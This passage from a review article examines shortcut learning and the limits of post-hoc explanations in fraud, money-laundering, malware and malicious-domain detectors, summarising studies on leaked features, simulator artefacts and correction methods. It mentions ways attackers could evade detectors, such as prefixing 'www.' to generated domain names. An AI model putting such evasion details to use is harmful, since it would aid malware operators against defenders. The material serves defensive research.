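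Šafář and colleagues show that the leaks exist but do not measure how much they raise scores. In *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) measured this for a related task, classifying addresses instead of transactions. The published address features summarise each address's whole history, and the usual split follows the order of the file instead of time. When Liang and colleagues recalculated the features using only what was known at the time of prediction and tested on later addresses, the F1 of a random forest fell from 0.846 to 0.291, and the forest no longer beat logistic regression, a simple linear model.

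Leakage is probably not the only reason for this drop. Crime changed during the period, and Weber and colleagues had already found that every method did badly after a dark-web market shut down. The address labels are also crude, because Elmougy and Liu call an address illicit if it is linked to at least one illicit transaction, apparently even if it only received the money.

Secrecy about the features caused other problems. Investigators could not use a model trained on the Elliptic data, because nobody outside the company knew how to compute its inputs for a new transaction. If an attribution gives most of the credit to "local feature 53", an analyst cannot tell from it whether the feature is spurious, and an institution legally required to explain its decision could not use the attribution in a notice. Elmougy and Liu added address information to the transactions because they believed it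 was missing, but the data already included much of it. Šafář and colleagues still cannot publish a corrected dataset, because Elliptic's licence forbids sharing modified versions, so they released software for building a new one.

Elliptic has a commercial reason to keep the feature definitions secret, and a full description might also help criminals. The definitions did not stay secret, but researchers had cited the dataset more than a thousand times before they came out. The labels are harder to check than the features, because Elliptic has not released the list of organisations behind them and outsiders have to trust its attributions.

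### When it is useful to recognise a known criminal

The sender is not a spurious feature for an exchange that wants to know where a deposit came from. If money arrives from a ransomware gang's wallet, the exchange has good reason to stop it, however ordinary the transfer looks. Uddin accepts this and does not consider the published models useless.

For that purpose, however, an exchange needs a good list of criminal wallets, which companies like Elliptic already sell. It gains little from a neural network that has memorised part of the list. A detector that relies on known senders will also miss gangs that nobody has identified yet, and it can miss known gangs that move their money to new addresses. Researchers also can't tell from the detector's score whether it has learned the patterns of laundering, which was the reason for creating Elliptic2.

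Models that classify senders by type can do somewhat better. Bellei and colleagues used GLASS to flag unlabeled subgraphs and asked a cryptocurrency exchange to check 52 of them that ended in deposits there. The exchange found that 14 of the account holders were potentially involved in illicit activity, and it had definitely linked eight of these to money laundering or fraud. Those eight make up 15% of the flagged accounts, compared with less than 0.1% of all the exchange's customers. The comparison is not quite fair because the exchange did not review similar deposits that the model had not flagged, but the difference is very large.

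It is less clear whether GLASS found these accounts by the shape of the transfers. At least 60 of the flagged subgraphs received their money from the same mixer, a service that hides the origin of coins, and at least 100 from the same anonymous trading bot. Many also contained "peeling chains", in which the owner repeatedly sends a small amount to an exchange and passes on the rest. GLASS could have flagged the subgraphs because of the source of the money or the pattern of transfers. In either case, the model led investigators to sources that were not on their list, which a lookup table could not have done.

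### Balances in simulated payments

Banks rarely publish their customers' payments, so researchers often use simulated ones. One simulator, PaySim, is based on aggregated records from a real mobile money service. Its public dataset has 6,362,620 payments, of which 8,213 (0.13%) are fraudulent. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) trained XGBoost, a tree ensemble, on this data and got an average precision of 0.998.

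The score aroused suspicion, as did one feature in particular. It measured whether the sender's balance had changed by the amount of the payment:

$$d = \text{balance before} - \text{balance after} - \text{amount}$$

In a real payment system, d should nearly always be zero, apart from fees. In PaySim, it was below one currency unit for 99.45% of the frauds but only 21.3% of the legitimate payments, because the simulator's arithmetic is wrong for most legitimate payments.

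By itself, this check would catch about 8,170 frauds but also flag about 1.35 million legitimate payments, a precision of 0.6%. XGBoost must have combined it with other information, such as the type of payment, which would help because PaySim's frauds occur in only two of its five payment types.

Sharma deleted d, but the shortcut remained because a tree ensemble can reconstruct the relationship from the two balances and the amount, which were still in the data. For example, one branch might select payments where the balance afterwards is below 1 and both the balance before and the amount are between 490 and 510. These payments have a d close to zero. With 300 trees, the model can cover much of the range this way. An attribution for this second model would probably have divided the credit among these three fields, which belong in any fraud detector, so the shortcut would have been harder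 to notice than before.

Average precision fell to 0.768 only when Sharma removed both of the sender's balances. Some of that drop may have come from losing a real sign of fraud, since a thief who takes over an account often empties it, and the model could no longer detect that. Keeping the balances but correcting the simulator's arithmetic would have separated this effect from the model's reliance on the arithmetic errors.

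With the balances removed, Sharma also tested a language model as an investigator. Llama 3.3, released in 2024, received the classifier's score, its attributions and similar past cases for 60 payments that were difficult for the classifier. It judged 39 correctly, compared with 43 for the classifier's score alone. It overruled the classifier eight times and was wrong in six of them. Its written explanations were coherent each time and gave no indication of the errors. The sample is too small to show that the language model was worse than the classifier, and newer models may do better.

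### A shortcut in a payroll simulator

People who build a simulator can also introduce a shortcut when they add fraud to the simulated data. In *Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated personnel and payment records for imaginary companies. Their detectors had to find hidden links between a new employee or supplier and an existing employee. For example, a company might be paying someone who does no work through an account belonging to the manager's emergency contact.

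On the first version of the data, a graph neural network reached an average precision of 0.997, compared with 0.502 for rules like those an auditor might use. Chen and colleagues distrusted this result, so they removed every record about the people and payments and trained simple logistic regressions on the remaining network of connections. One regression used only how many links of each type the people and their neighbours had, without the chain between the two suspects. It still separated the frauds from innocent look-alikes with an AUC of 0.990.

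The code that planted the frauds caused this by giving the guilty employee an additional emergency contact. Of the 156 look-alikes, 48 were pairs who listed each other as emergency contacts, which none of the 144 frauds did. The graph networks could therefore get near-perfect scores by detecting how the simulator had inserted a fraud.

Chen and colleagues then used the same code to create an innocent twin for every fraud, with an identical pattern of links. The twins differ only in their control records, such as whether the employee declared a conflict of interest. Models given only the links now had AUCs between 0.493 and 0.514 at telling frauds from their twins, which is no better than guessing. They could still find the suspicious pairs among thousands of unconnected ones, but about half of the pairs they ranked highest would be innocent, since each fraud has one twin.

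One type of graph network had an average precision of 0.663 on new companies from the repaired simulator, down from 0.973 on the first version. Gradient boosting on chains of shared accounts, addresses and contacts did better, at 0.823. The scores on the repaired simulator no longer depend on the shortcut that Chen and colleagues found, but they do depend on how often each relevant record looks suspicious. Chen and colleagues set this at 70% of frauds and 15% of innocent twins, and did not estimate these rates from real cases.

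### Real bank data

There is little public evidence on whether detectors in banks rely on similar shortcuts. Uddin makes no claim about bank networks, and the survey *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) suggests that the Elliptic data may be fundamentally different from bank transactions. Other financial datasets that researchers can access may be small. The survey describes one from online gambling with 4,700 observations, 1,200 of them flagged for possible laundering.

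Bank customers use the same account for years, so a bank's data probably resemble Elliptic2 more than Elliptic++ in this respect. If a bank splits its transfers at random into training and test sets, most senders in the test set will also appear in training, and a model can learn their records. The labels may add to the problem because they often come from the bank's own investigators, who can only confirm laundering by customers they have looked at. A model trained on these labels may learn whom the investigators tend to investigate.

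Banks could test this without publishing customer data. They could compare their detectors with a lookup of each sender's past record, which requires no machine learning, on both familiar and new customers to see how much the detectors improve on the lookup.

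## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts nobody suspected

Comparing a laundering detector with a lookup of past senders takes little effort, but somebody first has to suspect that the detector relies on senders. Explanations can help an analyst confirm that suspicion, or draw attention to a feature nobody suspected. The second use is more valuable, because developers often don't know which artefacts their data contain. It is also harder to evaluate, because researchers can score an explanation method only if they already know the shortcut it should find.

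### Planted signals in X-ray images

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted the shortcuts themselves. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds in photographs. For some networks, they gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

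To verify that a network f had learned the signal, they took images that it did not assign to the chosen class j, added the signal and counted how many switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \mid f(x) \ne j\big)$$

A network counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then used an index of visual similarity to compare the maps from four attribution methods. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. The table shows bone-age results for integrated gradients and for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

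| Comparison | Good result | Integrated gradients, tag | Integrated gradients, blur | Guided backpropagation, tag | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map and an ideal map, for images with the signal | High | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Flawed and sound networks' maps, for images without the signal | Low | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Flawed and sound networks' maps, for images with the signal | Low | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

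The first row shows how well the methods detect a known signal. Both methods highlighted the tag when the image contained it, but neither revealed the blur. The third row shows false alarms. The maps often highlighted the tag even for sound networks that did not use it.

The second row simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the signal and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give this engineer no warning of the tag. This is not obvious for integrated gradients, where 0.35 means that the flawed and sound networks' maps looked rather different. But two sound networks might differ just as much, and an engineer with only the flawed network would have nothing to compare it with.

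Two other kinds of explanation also depended on the user knowing what to look for. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, they could not distinguish the flawed networks from the sound ones. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the network's error for a given image. They identified tagged training images if the engineer started from a tagged image.

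Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

In a separate study, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is an attribution method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

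| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the flawed network. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt. Even with a warning, only the participants who saw TCAV's results rejected the network. The participants were not specialists in dogs or auditing, and experts might have done better.

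### Later methods for unknown signals

All these experiments used images, which differ in many ways from the security and payment data in the earlier sections. But the main difficulty, separating spurious from relevant features without domain knowledge, seems to be general. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also describes this difficulty. It covers methods that group many explanations so that an expert can review the recurring patterns instead of one map at a time.

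Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, applied this idea to sound recordings. Their method collects the moments that explanations highlight and groups them into concepts, which a person then listens to. It showed, for example, that one classifier used laughter to predict applause. The listener doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance, but must still recognise it as one. The researchers also chose recordings with known correlations.

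*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) introduces BEE, which looks for spurious correlations in a model's weights and names them. It needs no counterexamples, such as applause without laughter. This addresses the problem of the missing tag more directly, because the analyst does not have to find an input that contains the signal. The experiments covered images, language and medicine, where a name like "laughter" or "snow" is easy to understand, but a shortcut in byte 49 of a network session would be harder to name.

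### Why Shapley values can mislead about malware

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026), Mohseni, Raff and Gaur argue that SHAP's mathematical guarantees provide little information about malicious behaviour. Their objections concern SHAP's two ways of handling absent features. Conditional SHAP averages over real files that match the features still present, while interventional SHAP fills in the absent features from other files.

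Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the detector ignores. Suppose a detector gives packed files a score of 1 and all others 0, without considering the compiler, and half of all files are packed. For a packed file built with the programming tool Delphi, the credit for Delphi is half the difference between the average score of Delphi files and the average score of all files:

$$r_{\text{Delphi}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[f \mid \text{Delphi}] - E[f]\big)$$

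| Share of Delphi files that are packed | Credit for packing | Credit for Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The detector does not treat Delphi as a sign of either malware or a harmless program, although an analyst might conclude the former from the first row and the latter from the second.

Correlated features can also hide a shortcut. When m features carry exactly the same information, as in the earlier example of the store and the SMS messages, each receives 1/m of the credit, because only the first one added changes the score. A spurious property that leaves traces in twenty features could therefore be missing from an analyst's top ten features even if it affected the verdict more than any other property.

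Interventional SHAP seems better for finding out what a detector uses because it gives no credit to features the detector ignores. However, it may combine the header of one program with the imported functions of another. Mohseni and colleagues prove that such mixtures are distributed differently from real files whenever the groups of features depend on one another, as is the case in the three malware datasets they examined. They did not count how many of the mixtures are impossible. Network traffic has the same problem, which the protocol-aware methods described earlier try to avoid. The credit each feature receives also depends on the reference data, as it did for the two credit notices.

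Their main experiment used the tree ensembles LightGBM and XGBoost on the EMBER-2018 benchmark, where both had an AUC of 0.990. When they gave each of 20 features an exact copy, the original features lost 49.5% of their credit with LightGBM, close to the 50% the theory predicts. As they added up to 100 copies, the average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost. XGBoost's results were erratic, with some groups of features losing more than 80% and others briefly gaining credit.

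The theory predicts a much larger loss with so many copies. Mohseni and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the trees making little use of the additional copies. But that means the researchers must have retrained the detectors on the copied features, although they describe the detectors as fixed. Some of the credit probably moved because the new trees used the copies, in which case SHAP reflected the change correctly.

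They recommend using SHAP only as a limited diagnostic, with the data distribution stated explicitly and the explanations validated by domain experts. Stating the distribution would at least make two analyses comparable. They did not test whether these steps help analysts find artefacts, and an expert who checks only the highest-ranked features could still miss a shortcut whose attribution is spread across many features.

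### Rankings that change with retraining

When features are correlated, retraining a model can change which one ranks as most important, even if each attribution is exactly right for its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Developers who retrain it with different random seeds may find that income is the most important feature about half the time and debt-to-income ratio the other half.

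A computer-checked proof shows that no ranking of features can match each model, stay the same after retraining, and decide between every pair of features. If two equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, a ranking that matches each model has to change when one model replaces the other. The conflict can be avoided only by leaving the two features tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings of this kind.

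Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This could help find shortcuts, because a spurious feature that dominates only some of the models would still show up in the average. Averaging is less suitable for a notice to a rejected applicant, because the reasons should come from the model that made the decision, even if another seed would have produced different ones.

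### A limit on what attributions can establish

Another theorem concerns an analyst who already suspects a feature and wants to know whether small changes to it affect the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that, like SHAP and integrated gradients, have two properties. The first is completeness, described earlier for integrated gradients. The second is that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

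With only one feature, completeness means the attribution equals the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. The table shows three models with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2.

| Score as x increases from 0 | Attribution at x = 2 | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 1 | None |
| Rises steadily by 0.5 per unit | 1 | Score rises |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls by 1 per unit | 1 | Score falls |

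Sundararajan and colleagues used the first model to criticise plain gradients, which assign the feature an attribution of zero at x = 2. For the question asked here, zero is correct and an attribution of 1 is misleading.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this always happens if the class of possible models is rich enough. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, there is a model with both. Any rule that judges the behaviour from the attribution alone therefore satisfies, in the worst case,

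$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting that the model responds to the feature when it does, and specificity is the probability of concluding that the model does not respond to it when it does not. Guessing by coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which is exactly at this limit.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, with some of the baseline data lying outside the range of interest. The possible models must also include piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The paper predicts that the result extends to features with more than a few separate values, but this would still exclude binary features, such as whether an app requests a permission. The result also describes the worst case, so the networks that training produces might be easier to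 explain.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

Their alternative is to change the suspected feature many times and look at the score. If the score cannot change faster than L times the change in the feature, n random changes of up to δ detect an effect of at least ε with a probability of

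$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect a single feature's effect 92% of the time. When ten features have to change together, it takes about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. An analyst who suspects one feature can therefore test it directly with few queries, but searching all combinations this way quickly becomes impractical.

### Measures of explanation quality in fraud detection

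*Explainable AI in Insider Financial Fraud Detection Models*, a review of 107 works, reports that research on explainable fraud detection depends heavily on post-hoc attributions. Few researchers check the quality of these attributions. In *Methodological Challenges in Explainable AI for Fraud Detection*, Zafar and Wu reviewed 49 articles and found that more than 80% used the model's predictive performance as a stand-in for the quality of its explanations. This substitution is especially misleading when a model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut itself produces the good performance.

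Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, cite this figure and measured the explanations directly. They used 590,540 online card payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. For stability, they ranked the features by SHAP importance in 30 random samples of 200 payments and calculated Kendall's W:

$$W = \frac{12 \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2 (n^3 - n)}$$

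Here m is the number of samples, n is the number of features and Rᵢ is the sum of feature i's ranks. W is 1 if all the rankings agree and close to 0 if they are unrelated. To assess faithfulness, they measured the AUC with only the top-ranked features and the drop in AUC without those features.

| Model | Kendall's W | AUC with only the top five features | Drop in AUC without the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
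| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 0.991 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.496 | 0.495 | 0.553 |

A transformer had a W of 0.509, so the rankings for both deep networks were much less stable than those for the trees. Warnecke and colleagues also found instability when they explained deep malware detectors with SHAP. A graph neural network had a W of 1.000, but its ranking was of 64 internal numbers that an investigator could not interpret.

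Uddin and Aziz consider XGBoost's explanations suitable for regulatory documentation and describe the LSTM's faithfulness as near chance. But XGBoost's top five features gave an AUC of 0.5, which is also chance. Its explanations may still be right, because masking more than 400 features creates very unusual payments. Some of the LSTM figures must be errors. For example, the reported AUC with ten features is −0.0014, and an AUC cannot be negative.

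Stability is also a weak test for shortcuts, because the ranking would be perfectly stable if a detector relied on the same spurious feature for every payment.

### What explanations reveal about the training data

Detailed explanations can also compromise privacy. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) tested whether an attacker could use a payment's SHAP values to tell if that payment had been in the training data. It compared one XGBoost model trained on pooled data with a combination of three models, each trained by a simulated bank on its own data. It also tested adding random noise to either the combined model's explanations or the combined model itself. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so random guessing would give a PR-AUC of 0.5.

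| Set-up | Attacker's accuracy | PR-AUC of the fraud model | Top ten features preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 61.7% | 0.901 | 100% |
| Three banks combined | 51.6% | 0.899 | 100% |
| Three banks, noise in the explanations | 49.8% | 0.899 | 80% |
| Three banks, noise in the model | 49.9% | 0.504 | 70% |

Adding noise to the explanations left the model's predictions unchanged, whereas adding it to the model itself made the model useless. However, most of the privacy gain came from combining the banks' models. The attacker scored 51.6% before any noise was added, which was already indistinguishable from guessing, since a test on 1,200 explanations has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

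The damage to individual explanations may also be greater than the 80% suggests. Gul and Homayounvala limited each vector of 40 attributions to a length of 0.8 and added noise with a scale of about 0.67. If the attributions were of similar size, each would be at most about 0.13, much smaller than the noise. The 80% therefore probably refers to importance averaged over many payments. An auditor might be able to use such averages, but a bank could not use the noisy values to explain a single decision.

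The 61.7% comes from conditions that favour the attacker. The researchers deliberately made the pooled model overfit its training data, and the attacker learned from explanations whose membership it already knew. The figure also comes from a single run, and results in earlier versions of the experiment ranged from about 20% to 52%.

### Cases in which explanations worked

Explanations have exposed real shortcuts, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that the analysts often suspected or knew about them beforehand. In a well-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but they had chosen the training photographs to produce that shortcut.

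In several of the malware studies, researchers already knew about the bias in their data when explanations revealed the shortcut. Liu and colleagues had deliberately combined old malware with new benign apps before their explanations pointed to an advertising library from 2013. Arp and colleagues knew that their malware came from different stores when they found play.google.com among the detector's strongest weights.

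In their VPN audit, Jacobs and colleagues came closer to discovering an unsuspected shortcut, because they used the surrogate tree to find the missing Ethernet header. However, they were already looking for shortcuts, and they had the raw recordings and the expertise to interpret them.

An explanation can highlight a shortcut in a single byte or permission, just as it can highlight the hospital tag. A shortcut spread over several ordinary features, such as the arithmetic error in Sharma's simulated payments, is more like the blur, which is harder for an explanation to single out. Anyone who controls a model can also manipulate its explanations, which gives an outside analyst another reason to test the model directly.

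## Removing spurious features and building interpretable detectors

Once analysts have found a shortcut, developers can try to remove it from the detector or build a new detector whose decisions people can follow without a separate explanation method. Detectors of machine-generated domain names are a good test of the first approach because researchers have measured how much each removal reduces performance.

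### Detecting machine-generated domain names

Malware on an infected computer needs to contact a server from which its operator sends commands. If the server's address never changed, defenders could block it. Many malware families therefore contain a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which produces a long list of pseudo-random domain names such as x3k9q0vbt2ma.com, and the infected computer tries them one by one. The operator can compute the same list and needs to register only one name, while defenders would have to block them all. The other lookups fail, leaving a trail of requests for domains that do not exist.

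Healthy computers also request such domains, for instance after a typing error. In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) examined a leading detector, a convolutional network that reads only the domain name, character by character. They trained it on names from 106 DGAs and an equal number of harmless names from failed lookups on RWTH Aachen University's network. It was 99.86% accurate, with false alarms on 0.26% of the harmless names.

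To find out what the network had learned, they applied five white-box explanation methods to about 1.2 million other names, grouped similar explanations and reviewed the groups by hand. The review made them suspicious of five properties, which they checked against the data.

| Property | Harmless names | Malware names |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Can be far longer than 59 characters | At most 59 characters |
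| Dots | 7.1 on average | 1.1 on average, never more than 2 |
| Prefix "www." | 3,382 names | 183 names |
| Ending, such as .com | 274 endings occur only here | 115 endings occur only here |
| Validity | 7.6% are invalid, for example because the ending does not exist | All valid |

Some of these shortcuts make evasion easy. When Drichel and Meyer put "www." in front of the malware domain names that the network had detected, it missed 74% of them. Fewer than 1% of the training names had this prefix, so a spurious feature can have a large effect even if it is rare in the training data.

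They also removed the malware family Mirai from the training data and tested the network on Mirai's names. It caught every name ending in .online or .tech but missed every name ending in .support. Without Mirai, neither .tech nor .support occurred in the training data. The explanations suggest that the network caught the .tech names by luck, reacting to their last two letters because Switzerland's ending .ch appeared in 2,063 malware names and only 51 harmless ones.

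Drichel and Meyer call the ending a valid signal in the available data, but a poor one to rely on because an attacker can change it freely.

### Performance without the shortcuts

To remove spurious features, Drichel and Meyer deleted everything except the part of each domain name that the owner registers, which is "example" in www.example.com. They also discarded invalid names and kept only one name for each registered part, so that the network could not score well by repeatedly recognising the university's own domain.

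| Input to the network | Accuracy | Malware names found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full names, original data | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| Full names, valid and without repeats | 96.9% | 98.1% | 4.2% |
| Without the ending | 95.4% | 97.9% | 7.1% |
| Registered part and ending | 93.1% | 93.7% | 7.6% |
| Registered part only | 89.1% | 88.8% | 10.5% |

The second row still uses full names, so its extra errors come from the change in the data, which removed many easy cases. Deleting the rest of the name lowered accuracy by another 7.8 points. Two DGAs, Redyms and Ud3, became completely undetectable.

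The results on real traffic were better than the last row suggests. Drichel and Meyer trained the reduced detector on data up to November 2017 and tested it on 311 million failed lookups that Siemens recorded in April 2019. It found 85.7% of a DGA's names on average. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless names, probably because real traffic repeats many harmless names that are easy to classify. It found every name from three of the four DGAs that were new since the training period, but only 15% of the names from the fourth, Nymaim2. Drichel and Meyer did not report how the original detector performed on the same traffic, so it is unclear whether removing the shortcuts helped the detector generalise.

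Even a rate of 0.5% would mean about 1.6 million false alarms in that month, so Drichel and Meyer advise against acting on a single name and propose a system that also considers which computer made the request. Suppose a computer looks up 20 nonexistent domains and the system raises an alarm if the detector flags at least five. With a detection rate of 85.7%, an infected computer would almost certainly trigger an alarm. If errors were independent, a healthy computer would trigger one in about 1 in 20 million cases. In practice they are not independent, because a misconfigured program may request the same odd name all day, but counting by computer should still help a great deal.

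The proposed system runs the reduced detector alongside the original one. If only the reduced detector raises an alarm, an attacker may be exploiting a shortcut. If only the original does, the domain name may come from a DGA that the reduced detector cannot recognise. Drichel and Meyer say that this system is free of the biases they found and maintains the detection rate of earlier detectors, but they report no separate score for the combined system. Part of the problem also seems to remain, because only the original detector can find Redyms and Ud3, so their operators might evade both detectors by adding "www.".

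### How the general corrections work

Deleting a spurious feature from the training data is the simplest correction, and it was enough for the authorship classifiers. Deletion fails if the model can reconstruct the feature from other features, as Sharma's fraud detector did with the simulated balances.

Developers can instead rebalance the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. They divide the examples into groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature. With the app store as the spurious feature, the groups would be malware and benign apps from each of two stores. They can then collect more examples for the small groups, or give those groups more weight. Group DRO, a widely used method, trains the model to do well on whichever group g it finds hardest:

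$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{k \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y^{(k)}\big)$$

Here n_g is the number of examples in the group. A detector that relies on the store will do badly on malware from the official store, so it cannot achieve a low value.

A penalty on attribution works on the model directly. If b is the spurious feature, developers add a term to the loss that grows with the gradient for b:

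$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial b}\right)^2$$

For the earlier detector with the score 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1ab, the gradient with respect to the store feature b is 0.4 when a = 1, so the penalty is 0.16λ. Training will reduce the store's weight until reducing it further would increase the prediction loss more than it lowers the penalty. Like gradient explanations, the penalty can miss a feature's effect, because a network's score can be flat around b = 0 and b = 1 and still jump between them.

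In images, a spurious feature such as a colour cast has no column of its own. Developers then look for a direction v in the network's activations that corresponds to it, by comparing examples with and without the feature. They can penalise sensitivity to this direction, as the method RR-ClArC does, or remove it from the activations h, as P-ClArC does. With v of length 1 and z as the average activations of examples without the feature,

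$$h' = h - \big(v \cdot (h - z)\big)\, v$$

After this projection, all examples have the same value along the direction v. If a genuine feature points partly in the same direction, the network loses part of that feature too.

Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, using a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the genuine features and that the last layer gives too much weight to the spurious feature.

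### Which corrections need labels

All the methods in the previous section except plain deletion require developers to know which examples contain the spurious feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared four of them with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which does not need this information. CFKD alters each image slightly until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, an irrelevant feature changed the prediction, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

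The comparison used nine versions of five image datasets. In one, a watermark predicted whether a person was smiling. In another, a colour cast, which revealed the hospital, predicted cancer. Eight versions had 1,000 images each, and the smallest groups had eight training images. The table gives the mean of the four groups' accuracies, calculated from the results for each dataset. For the last column, Delzer and Bender inferred the labels by clustering attribution maps.

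| Correction | Needs labels | Nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | Same five, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Retraining the last layer | Yes | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Projection (P-ClArC) | Yes | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Penalty (RR-ClArC) | Yes | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | No | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

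On the other four datasets, the clustering produced no usable labels, so the first four methods would have required someone to label the images by hand. The clustering sometimes found the wrong feature, such as a black bar that covered part of a few images. Automatic clustering almost never worked, and Delzer and Bender had to draw most of the clusters by hand, knowing what they were looking for. Poor labels can also lower accuracy. On images of ovarian follicles, the penalty raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with inferred ones.

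CFKD's lead depends on the teacher that judges the altered images. In the experiments, this was a second network trained on unbiased data, which developers with a biased dataset would not have, so in practice a human expert would have to judge them. CFKD also brought no improvement on one version of the cancer data. Bender is one of CFKD's developers. The test put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage, because the network had usually memorised the few images available for it, so training on them again could add nothing. On the follicle images, with 93 images per group, last-layer retraining raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

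These results may not carry over to security data. An altered program must still work, and judging whether it is still malicious is harder than judging whether a person is still smiling. The same idea would be easy to apply to domain names, however, because a malware name with "www." in front of it is still a malware name. Developers could add millions of such examples to the training data. Drichel and Meyer considered generating longer malware names to balance the lengths, but decided against it because their other changes had nearly balanced them already.

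### Training a detector to be easier to explain

In *FINER*, He, Lou and colleagues (2023) used explanations during training for a different purpose. They wanted attributions to match more closely what a detector uses, so that analysts would spend less time searching through malware. During additional training, their method finds the parts of each flagged program that contribute most to the verdict, and uses them to create three kinds of new example:

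| New example | Label |
|---|---|
| Detected malware with the highlighted parts replaced by benign code | Benign |
| Detected malware with everything else replaced by benign code | Malicious |
| A false alarm with either portion replaced | Benign |

He and colleagues trained detectors to base their verdicts on the parts that the explanation highlights. They also explained verdicts in terms of whole units, such as functions, because single instructions mean little to an analyst. They tested the method on three detectors, including VulDeePecker and the Android detector DAMD. Depending on the detector, their measure of interpretability improved by 21% to 82% without a loss of accuracy. Combining several attribution methods improved the explanations by a further 10% to 17%.

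A more faithful explanation does not make the detector's features more genuine. If a detector recognises malware by its packer, the method will highlight traces of the packer. It will then train the detector to classify malware without those traces as benign and benign code containing them as malicious, which could strengthen the shortcut. He and colleagues say that a detector should rely on meaningful features and not artefacts, but the new labels come from the detector's own explanations, so they cannot distinguish between the two.

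### The case for interpretable models

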